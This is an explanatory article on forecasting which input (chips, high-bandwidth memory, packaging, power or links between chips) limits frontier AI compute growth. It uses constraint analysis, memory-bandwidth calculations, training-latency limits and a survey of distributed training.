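# Forecasting Which Input Will Limit Frontier AI Scaling Next

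## What it means for an input to limit AI computing

Modern AI runs on computing power, or "compute", which is the capacity to do very large amounts of arithmetic quickly. Companies get it by filling buildings with specialised chips and supplying them with electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth requires more chips, memory, factories, power, data and money. If one of these lags, the others sit unused or go to other customers. Forecasters, investors and governments therefore want to know which one is limiting AI now and which will limit it next. Economics and operations research have a precise way to ask this question, and a fair amount of public argument goes wrong by ignoring it.

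### From lithography machine to answer

The supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the world's only EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that chip factories, or fabs, use these machines on wafers, which are thin circular slices of silicon, typically 300 mm across.

Chipmakers turn logic wafers into processors, which do the arithmetic. Leading-edge logic wafers are those made with the newest manufacturing processes, now 3 and 2 nanometres. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Memory wafers are made into DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor. HBM is designed for high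 memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory, because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle.

TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The result is an accelerator, a chip built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

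Accelerators go into servers and racks along with ordinary processors, switches and cooling, and the racks go into a building with a power supply. The links that carry data between chips, racks and data centres are called the interconnect. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that accelerators use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. A gigawatt of compute, meaning the accelerators and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt, therefore includes roughly 400,000 accelerators.

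AI computing is used either for training, which produces a model, or for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Analysts give the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. They add up chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

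Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and about eight weeks after packaging starts. An input's lead time, the time from deciding to expand it to having more of it, is usually much longer. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median power plant's wait for a grid connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Shortages of packaging and grid connections can look equally severe today but last for very different lengths of time.

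### The smallest supply sets the output

Wafers and megawatts can be compared only after both are converted into amounts of the same output. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers (reported in Kandek 2026). At those rates, 550,000 of the 3 nm wafers are enough for ten gigawatts, while 1.1 million memory wafers are enough for only six and a half.

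Write *s* for the supply of an input and *a* for the amount that each gigawatt needs. If the recipe is fixed, then

output = min(*s₁*/*a₁*, *s₂*/*a₂*, …, *sₙ*/*aₙ*).

The binding input is the only one for which an extra unit would raise output now. Slack is supply that goes unused because something else is short. Both ideas come from linear programming, a mathematical method for getting the best result from limited resources. Course notes from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln define a resource's shadow price as the rate at which the best achievable result changes with the amount of that resource. At the optimum, the product of each resource's slack and shadow price is zero, a theorem that the University of British Columbia teaches as complementary slackness. This means that if some of an input is left over, an extra unit of it would not raise output.

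Here is an example with invented numbers. Each supply is in gigawatts of compute a year, and memory makers then add four gigawatts' worth.

| Input | Supply | Slack | Supply after memory expands | Slack after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging | 14 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Logic | 12 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Powered sites | 11 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Memory | 9 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| **Output** | **9** | | **11** | |

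In a simple example, there is enough memory for 9 gigawatts of AI computing, enough power for 11 and enough logic for 12. Memory is the limit, so each extra gigawatt's worth of memory adds one gigawatt of output. If memory makers expand supply to 13, output rises only to 11, because power becomes the limit. A forecast based only on the memory makers' announcement would have been 13. The next limit depends on how far each input expands. If builders then raise powered sites to 15, logic limits output to 12, and once logic grows too, memory is the limit again at 13. Something similar has happened in the industry, where SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a shift in the limit from packaging and data-centre power to logic and memory wafers.

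Definitions of a limiting input can disagree when two inputs are tied. Suppose memory makers had added exactly two gigawatts, so that memory and power both stood at 11. *Linear programming* (University of Lisbon, 2019) uses the textbook definition of a binding constraint, one that the best plan uses up exactly, so both would bind. But one more gigawatt of either alone would add no computing, so neither binds under the stricter definition above. Only expanding both together would help. A well-coordinated industry would tend towards such ties, since nobody wants to pay for unused capacity.

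A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace, whether or not it is currently scarce. In the example, packaging has five gigawatts of slack and a shadow price of zero, but output would fall to zero if its only supplier stopped work. Shadow prices describe the effects of small changes in supply, so they don't capture the effect of a large disruption such as an export ban.

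### When the recipe can change

The minimum rule assumes that every gigawatt needs the same mix of inputs, but chip designers can change the mix, for instance by putting less memory on each chip. In another invented example, the supplies are the original ones, but designers also offer a lean chip that needs a quarter less memory per gigawatt and does 85% of the useful work. Switching entirely to lean chips would fill all 11 gigawatts of sites and do 9.35 gigawatts' worth of work, slightly more than the 9 from standard chips alone. Combining three gigawatts of standard chips with eight of lean ones would use up both the memory and the sites and do 9.8 gigawatts' worth of work.

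Memory and sites now each partly limit output. One more gigawatt's worth of memory adds 0.6 to output, and one more gigawatt of sites adds 0.4. How much memory limits output depends on how much work a chip loses when it has less memory. If the lean chip did less than 75% of the standard chip's work, it would do less work per unit of memory, so nobody would want it and memory would again be the only limit.

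Supply can adjust as well as demand. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use leading-edge logic, and in 2024 and 2025 the four main US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of it. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in those years than memory or packaging because AI buyers could outbid other customers without waiting for a new factory. The table's 12 for logic therefore rose with the price AI companies would pay.

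Software and system design also affect which inputs limit AI computing. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform runs the memory-heavy phase of inference on one set of chips and the arithmetic-heavy phase on another. According to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, this makes much fuller use of both arithmetic and bandwidth without changing any chip's peak figures.

### Three different outputs

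So far, "output" has meant gigawatts a year for the whole world. People who argue about AI scaling often mean something else by it, and the limiting input can depend on the meaning.

One way an input can limit AI computing is by capping the size of the largest single training run. The largest publicly known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A run needs thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, often for weeks, and *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the think tank CSIS, stresses that much of that time can go to waiting for memory and the network. A run is therefore limited by the chips, power and interconnect available in one place, and a country with plenty of electricity overall may have no single site with enough. Developers could also spread a run out, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites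 thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run out reduces the power needed at each site but puts a heavier load on the links between sites.

"AI computing" can also mean one company's total computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the chips' rated peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which no real run reaches, that fleet could complete Grok 4's training in under two days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take less than three weeks. The total number of chips therefore did not cap the size of a run. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

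A company's computing can also grow faster than the world's for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two leading companies together hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Until a company holds most of the world's compute, its own limit may be money or contracts, even though factories limit the total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as factory output.

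Finally, an input can limit the world's total AI computing, which is where wafers, memory and packaging matter most. However, not all the chips sold are running yet. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Training and inference pull apart

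The same chip can also be limited by different inputs depending on the job. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits inference. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same rated arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 76% more memory, which is also faster. *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, a guide from the chip rental company GMI Cloud, cites Nvidia's claim that the H200 runs one language model up to 1.9 times as fast, which is a vendor's best case. If that figure is right, the H100 does 53% of the H200's work with 57% of its memory, so putting less memory on each chip would not make scarce memory go further for that job.

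If training in the invented example loses only 3% of its output on lean chips, one more gigawatt of sites is worth 0.88 and one more gigawatt's worth of memory is worth 0.12. With the same supplies, power is nearly the only limit on training, while memory is the only limit on an inference job like Nvidia's. Real growth figures also differ by workload. According to Epoch AI's data page *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so counting them misses much of that difference.

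### Why growth rates do not settle it

An input can grow slowest without being the scarcest, so the popular shortcut of looking for the slowest-growing input can pick the wrong one. The online calculator for Stanford University's *Economics of the AI Supercycle*, a seminar taught by an investor from Altimeter Capital, uses this shortcut. Its default annual growth rates are 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, against 310% for demand. It therefore returns energy as the current bottleneck and gives 15% as the growth of usable compute. The accompanying text cites Liebig's law of the minimum, the old farming rule that the scarcest nutrient sets the harvest, but that law is about the amount of each nutrient rather than its growth rate.

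In the invented example, memory starts at 9 and grows 28% a year, powered sites start at 11 and grow 15% a year, and logic and packaging are not limiting. After one year, memory allows 11.5 and sites 12.7, so memory is still the limit and output has grown by 28%, not 15%. Power becomes the limit only after ln(11/9)/ln(1.28/1.15), or about 1.9 years. If sites had started at 20, this would take seven and a half years, but the calculator would give the same answer because the growth rates are the same. The slowest-growing input would eventually become the limit if the rates held for long enough, but which input is the limit today depends on the starting levels, which can't be inferred from the growth rates. The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and lists simplifications such as treating the inputs as independent and ignoring geography, but it doesn't mention the missing starting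 levels.

The rates also measure different things. The 28% for memory bandwidth is the improvement from one generation of chips to the next. Total bandwidth across all AI chips shipped has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, because there are also far more chips. Demand for HBM still outran supply. An input can grow faster than nearly all others and still be in short supply if buyers want even more of it.

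For energy, the 15% is hard to reconcile with the chips the industry has been installing. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient annually, so each year's chips need roughly 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

An input can also grow slowly because nobody needs more of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades, and warns that a system that has not had to grow may be bad at it. But those two decades are weak evidence of how fast the system could have grown. Builders may also have secured their power early. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, saying in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him they started work on power five or six years earlier and that their bottleneck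 was silicon. Customers who want more wafers have an incentive to tell TSMC this, but their claim does address whether there is slack in the power supply, which is the relevant question.

Slack, or unused capacity, is hard to observe directly. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone do not show which input is limiting, since two accelerators can use very different amounts of memory, packaging and logic. Epoch AI instead converts each chip into its components and subtracts the total from estimated world supply. The remainder includes idle capacity, but also stockpiles, purchases by companies outside the data, and error, so Epoch AI advises reading it as a rough direction and not as a measure of unused capacity.

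## Performance calculations: memory bandwidth and links between chips

Slack in a chip is easier to measure than slack in a supply chain, because chipmakers publish how fast each part of the chip runs. A few of these numbers are enough to calculate what fraction of the time a processor waits for its memory.

### Which part of the chip is waiting

To run a model, a chip has to move numbers out of memory and then multiply and add them. It can do both at once, so in the best case a job takes as long as the slower of the two:

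time ≥ max(operations ÷ FLOP per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

The roofline model estimates whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory speed will limit a job. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, list Nvidia's GB200 with 192 GB of memory, which it reads at 8 terabytes (TB) per second. The fleet totals in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* work out to about 5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. At those speeds, a job that does fewer than about 625 operations for each byte it reads leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

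The calculation below uses Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training Epoch AI knows in detail. It has 2 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many alternative blocks and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them, so any one token uses about 288 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill 2 TB, which is more than ten chips can hold. The calculation therefore treats a rack of 72 GB200 chips as one machine with 13.8 TB of memory, 576 TB per second of bandwidth and 3.6×10¹⁷ FLOP per second. This overstates the rack's performance because it ignores the links between the chips.

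Suppose the rack is serving a single user. The model generates one token at a time. For each token, the rack reads 288 GB of weights, which takes 0.5 milliseconds, and does one multiplication and one addition per weight, which takes 0.0016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy 0.3% of the time.

Serving many users together helps, because the rack can load a weight once and use it for everyone. In a large batch, the users' tokens need nearly all the experts, so each step reads the full 2 TB, which takes 3.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes as long as the read once the batch reaches about 2,170 users, compared with about 310 if every token used every weight. Mixture-of-experts models need much bigger batches to keep a chip busy because they do far less arithmetic per token.

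That batch leaves out the conversation so far, which the model has to consult before it writes each new token. To avoid recomputing everything, the chip stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this key-value cache at 16-bit precision as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes,

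where a head is one of several lookups that each layer runs in parallel. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this comes to 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. The example borrows those sizes, although Behemoth's own cache may well be larger. Every user has a separate cache, and the rack has to read all of it for each new token.

| Batch | Bytes read per step | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Arithmetic units busy |
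| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 user, no cache | 0.29 TB | 0.5 ms | 0.0016 ms | 0.3% |
| 2,170 users, no cache | 2.0 TB | 3.5 ms | 3.5 ms | 100% |
| 2,170 users, 4,000 tokens each | 4.9 TB | 8.5 ms | 3.5 ms | 41% |
| 275 users, 128,000 tokens each | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 0.7 ms | 3% |

The last row stops at 275 users because their caches and the weights fill the rack's memory. Its arithmetic time includes searching the cache, which adds about 60% at that length.

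A larger batch would not help with long conversations. Once a conversation passes roughly 2,800 tokens, reading one user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, and each extra user adds more of both. Patel and Singh state more generally that memory bandwidth limits this part of the work at any batch size. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) point out in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that batching raises total output but can make each request slower.

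Reading a prompt is different, because the chip has all of the prompt's tokens from the start. It can load a weight once and apply it to every token, so a single prompt of 32,000 tokens gives the arithmetic units as much work per byte of weights as a batch of 32,000 users. On the example rack, the arithmetic for such a prompt takes over 50 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes only 3.5 milliseconds. The chip can't process an answer's tokens together this way when writing, since each token depends on the one before it. Arithmetic therefore limits the chip's speed while it reads a long prompt, and memory bandwidth limits it while it writes the answer.

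### Whether memory and links have kept up

Memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic speed between Nvidia's H100 and GB200, which launched about two years apart. Arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision rose about 2.5-fold, from 2×10¹⁵ to 5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while memory bandwidth rose about 2.7-fold, from 3 to 8 TB per second. The number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to transfer one byte from memory fell slightly, from about 670 to 625.

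The longer trend looks worse for memory. A 2024 Epoch AI study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 assumed that chips' arithmetic speed would keep growing 44% a year. The Stanford calculator uses 28% a year for memory bandwidth. If both rates held, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it moves to or from memory would double about every six years. Chip designers are spending heavily to avoid this. Patel and colleagues trace the memory capacity of Nvidia's largest chips from 80 GB on the A100 to a planned 1,024 GB on the Rubin Ultra, and find that memory's cost rose more than any other component's from the A100's generation to Blackwell Ultra.

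Links between chips are much slower than memory. In a GB200 rack, each chip has one port to the outside that carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second, 160 times slower than the chip reads its own memory. The bandwidth of the switches that route this traffic was growing 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year as of 2024, about as fast as arithmetic speed. Latency, the time a message takes to arrive however small it is, has barely improved. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. The largest training run that H100s could do efficiently was smaller than the largest for the older and slower A100s, because memory and links had fallen behind arithmetic speed.

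Adding memory to each chip may not leave any spare for long either. Patel and colleagues argue that developers respond to each increase with larger models and longer conversations until the memory is full again. The history of context lengths fits this argument. But developers have also worked hard to use less memory, and some of the savings are large.

### What the remedies save

The biggest savings have come from changing how models store their caches. Early models such as GPT-3 gave every head its own keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with GPT-3, far longer than it could handle, would have needed a cache of 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for its weights. Many newer models let groups of heads share one set, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 17.2 GB at that length, while a slightly smaller Llama 2 model would need 68.7 GB.

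The Chinese developer DeepSeek goes further by compressing keys and values into a shorter list of numbers, which cuts the cache to about a tenth of its size in the GPT-3 design, with comparable or better quality. A model that already shares keys and values would gain much less by switching. In the last row of the table, halving the cache would let the rack serve 550 users in the same 24 milliseconds, doubling its output.

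Lower precision helps much more in some cases than in others. Developers can store weights in 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Going from 8 bits to 4 would double the speed for the single user in the first row. With 275 long conversations, the weights take up only 2 of the 13.8 TB, so halving them makes room for only 23 more users, a gain of 8%. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of the example's 16 would double the number of users, provided the answers stayed as good. Shrinking the cache is harder than shrinking the weights, because a few of the numbers a large model computes as it runs are about a hundred times bigger than the rest, and simple rounding handles them poorly.

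In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were a short prompt. Each pass reads the weights and caches once, so if the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it reads about a third as much memory per token. The arithmetic spent on rejected tokens is wasted. This doesn't slow generation when the arithmetic units are idle 97% of the time, but it would slow down a batch that already kept them busy.

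Operators can also run reading and writing on different chips, as Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform does. In the example, reading a 32,000-token prompt used the memory's bandwidth for less than a tenth of the time. A chip built for reading could therefore use slower and cheaper memory, though it would need more bandwidth than the example suggests, since intermediate results also pass through memory. The finished cache then has to move to the writing chips. At 32,000 tokens it is about 10.5 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds through one chip's outside port or about 3 milliseconds through all 72 chips' ports. This split mainly saves expensive memory on the reading chips, and memory bandwidth still limits writing speed.

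Moving caches from HBM to ordinary memory or flash drives frees space in HBM, and Patel and colleagues describe the practice as already common. This works for paused conversations but not for active ones, which need their caches close to the processor.

The most drastic remedy is to keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself, as the chip companies Groq and Cerebras do. According to Patel and Singh, an off-chip memory read uses hundreds of times more energy than an on-chip operation, so this design greatly reduces energy use and delay. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte, and holding 2 TB would take a great many chips. The design therefore uses less HBM but more logic wafers.

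### How delay limits the size of one training run

Ordinary training uses each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits a single chip's performance. The difficulty is synchronizing thousands of chips.

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, measure how wrong the model's predictions were, and compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients before updating the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each group has to receive about two numbers per parameter to do this, regardless of how many groups there are.

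Developers also split the model, either by giving different layers to different chips or by slicing matrices across chips. Slicing requires the chips to communicate after almost every multiplication, so developers use it only over the fastest links. Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 chips, which held 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 groups of layers with 8 slices per group.

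Larger models make communication harder. The widely used Chinchilla scaling rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs a hundred times as much arithmetic. If the batch size stays the same, each training step needs only ten times as much. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs a hundred times as many chips, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step. Smaller pieces of work need more data per operation. Multiplying two matrices with *d* rows and columns takes about 2*d*³ operations and 3*d*² memory reads and writes, so halving *d* doubles the data moved per operation.

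Developers can overcome a bandwidth limit by paying for more bandwidth, but the delay in communication between chips is harder to reduce by spending more. In Epoch AI's calculation, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and after each one the chips exchange results, which takes about 9 microseconds. With 120 layers, a training step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips the developer adds.

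This sets a limit on the size of the model. Write *N* for the number of parameters, *B* for the tokens in a batch and *T* for the time available. The run has 20*N* tokens and so 20*N*/*B* steps, which gives

(20*N*/*B*) × 4 × layers × delay ≤ *T*.

A three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens allows a model of about 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train. Epoch AI called this limit the "latency wall".

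A larger batch means fewer steps, so the largest possible *N* rises in proportion to *B*. Training compute rises with the square of *N*, so in this formula a batch ten times larger raises the compute ceiling a hundredfold if the number of layers stays the same. In practice this works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens add little to what the model learns from each step.

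Epoch AI published these estimates in late 2024, when it put the largest known run at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. It expected training to start wasting a lot of hardware past about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, roughly three years away at the growth rates of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose model produced the estimates, rounded the two limits to 10²⁸ and 10³¹. They found that the specialised links then on sale could raise the first limit to about 10³⁰, and that better hardware alone was unlikely to add more than two orders of magnitude.

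The estimates depended heavily on batch size. Epoch AI's baseline assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A paper published a few days earlier found faster growth, close to the square root of the amount of training data. Under that rule, efficiency began to fall at about 3×10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times the baseline figure. Epoch AI said it did not know how the critical batch size grows at large scale and suspected that leading labs had measured it privately.

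Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 put the latency wall between 3×10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That is close to the estimate here, but the agreement is weak support for either number because the two calculations used different assumptions, and some of the differences cancelled out. The Epoch study started from batches of 60 million tokens instead of 4 million, allowed nine months for training, and assumed delays per layer about ten times as long.

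Evidence on batch size has since moved in favour of bigger runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. Epoch AI's extrapolation of later experiments by Bergsma and colleagues suggests a critical batch of about 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. Replacing 4 million with 1.1 billion in the formula raises the ceiling about 75,000-fold. The extrapolation is too long to treat as a forecast, but a ceiling that can move this far is a poor guide to when scaling will stop.

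The efficiency limit of 2×10²⁸ FLOP is much closer. Grok 4's training run was about 40 times smaller, so at fivefold annual growth, runs would reach the limit in a little over two years. If the limit is real, its effect would be gradual, with each added chip contributing less than the one before.

### Training across several sites

A training step that takes seconds leaves enough time for a signal to cross a continent. Data parallelism suits training across distant sites because they need to exchange results only once per step. Developers already split training over moderate distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one developer coordinating many sites. Transformer's *Decentralized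 training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft alone has signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites illustrates how far this could go. The sites would be next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. Their 3.7 million GB200 chips would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. This would take about 5×10²⁸ FLOP, or about 100 days at 30% of the chips' peak speed.

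With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of nearly five seconds each. Light in fibre takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. Sending the gradients for 72 trillion parameters takes about 0.2 seconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA. The exchange would lengthen the run by at most 5%. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

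This result also depends on the batch size. With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, the same run would have about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange would take almost as long as the computing. Far more fibre could shorten the exchange towards the 25-millisecond minimum set by the speed of light, which is about 9% of a step. The plan is therefore still feasible with small batches, but it would need several times as much fibre.

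Dedicated networks also add points of failure and need permits in many states. They suit only training methods that communicate rarely, so a company that built one would be betting against new methods that need constant communication.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo methods reduce the traffic between training sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. A later version sends one piece of the model at a time, at 4 bits per number, and needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

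The copies diverge while they train separately, which reduces quality somewhat. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six at 10,000 participants, and the same extrapolation gives about 1.8 at 23 sites. For a company that can afford dedicated fibre, a 5% delay is clearly better than that loss.

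Newer results suggest that the loss may be smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In simulations of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

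The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), compares the quality of models with up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on eight separate groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. The paper's 2-billion-parameter model, trained with about 20 times less compute, scored 60.1. Judging by that difference, a 1.5-fold loss of compute should lower the score by about 1.4 points. The actual gap was 0.3, and ordinary runs of the smaller model differed from each other by as much as 0.5. Splitting training across eight sites therefore appears to lose less than 1.5-fold in compute, at least for models of this size.

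The method also handles chip failures better. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training a single failure interrupts every chip. In the paper's simulations, chips split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could regroup around failures and 27% for ordinary training that couldn't. The announcement compares against 27%, but 58% is the fairer comparison. The real experiments ran on about a thousand chips.

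Public experiments of this kind are still much smaller than frontier training runs. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet with about 6×10²² FLOP. Its machines computed for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 7, so communication took about 16% of the run. By the end of 2025, the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used about 6×10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total, and Covenant AI was also training a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Compute in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up with the leading labs this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips.

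### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so memory limits it. Patel and colleagues argue that training as a whole is becoming more like inference as developers do more reinforcement learning.

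Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits the run more depends on the length of the attempts. On the example rack, writing one token takes about 4 microseconds in 4,000-token texts and about 87 microseconds in 128,000-token texts. Training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of producing it, or 16 to 21 microseconds at 30% of peak speed. With short attempts, the rack would spend most of its time on training, where arithmetic is the limit. With very long ones, it would spend about four times as long writing as training, and faster memory would speed up the run much more than faster arithmetic.

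The traffic between chips also changes, because the machines that write attempts don't need to exchange gradients with each other. They receive new weights from time to time and send back text, and 10,000 tokens of text is only tens of kilobytes. They can use weights that are often two to five updates old, so they can keep writing while new ones arrive. For its INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and the machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. Slow links do little to hold back this kind of training, which also weakens the case for limiting link speeds as a policy tool.

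### From one chip to all of them

Patel and Singh conclude that memory is the decisive constraint on running language models, and they read the current shortage of HBM as a sign that it has become the economic constraint too. Calculations like the ones above support the first claim for writing long answers, but the second needs other evidence because the calculations don't depend on how many chips exist. A GB200 writing answers in 128,000-token conversations would leave its arithmetic units idle 97% of the time even if there were a surplus of HBM.

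If Nvidia doubled the memory and memory bandwidth of every chip, the example rack could hold 597 long conversations instead of 275 and would write about 2.2 times as many tokens. If HBM were plentiful, the world's token output would rise by the same factor. But if memory makers were already selling all they could make, doubling the memory per rack would halve the number of racks, and total output would rise by only about 8%. In that case, the world's capacity for reading prompts would fall by nearly half, because half as many racks would be doing the arithmetic.

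Benchmarks have the same limitation because they also measure the output of a given machine. To estimate world output from output per rack, forecasters need to know how many racks manufacturers can build with the available memory, packaging and wafers.

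## Counting components: packaging, memory and logic wafers

No company publishes how many accelerators the world's factories could make. Epoch AI provides the closest substitute, which counts the components in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips and compares them with world supply.

### From chips sold to components used

Epoch AI first estimates, mainly from revenue, how many chips of each type the four companies sold each quarter. Because chips are sold eight weeks after packaging, it counts two-thirds of the packaging and memory in the chips sold each quarter as used in the previous quarter.

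Some chips use up components but don't appear in sales figures. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, most of it finished or half-finished products. In 2025 it wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after new US export rules blocked their sale. Epoch AI divides that sum by the estimated cost of making one H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips. This matches independent reports, which is some evidence that the cost estimates are sound.

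The design of each chip then gives the amount of each component. For memory, the calculation is

HBM used ($) = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield,

where the yield is the fraction of packages that work. A failed package wastes its memory too. Suppose Nvidia made a million B300 chips with 288 GB each, at an illustrative $12 per gigabyte and a 95% yield. They would use $3.6 billion of HBM, or 38% of the $9.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for world supply in the third quarter of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, the same chips would account for 48%. Errors in the assumed price therefore carry straight through to the share.

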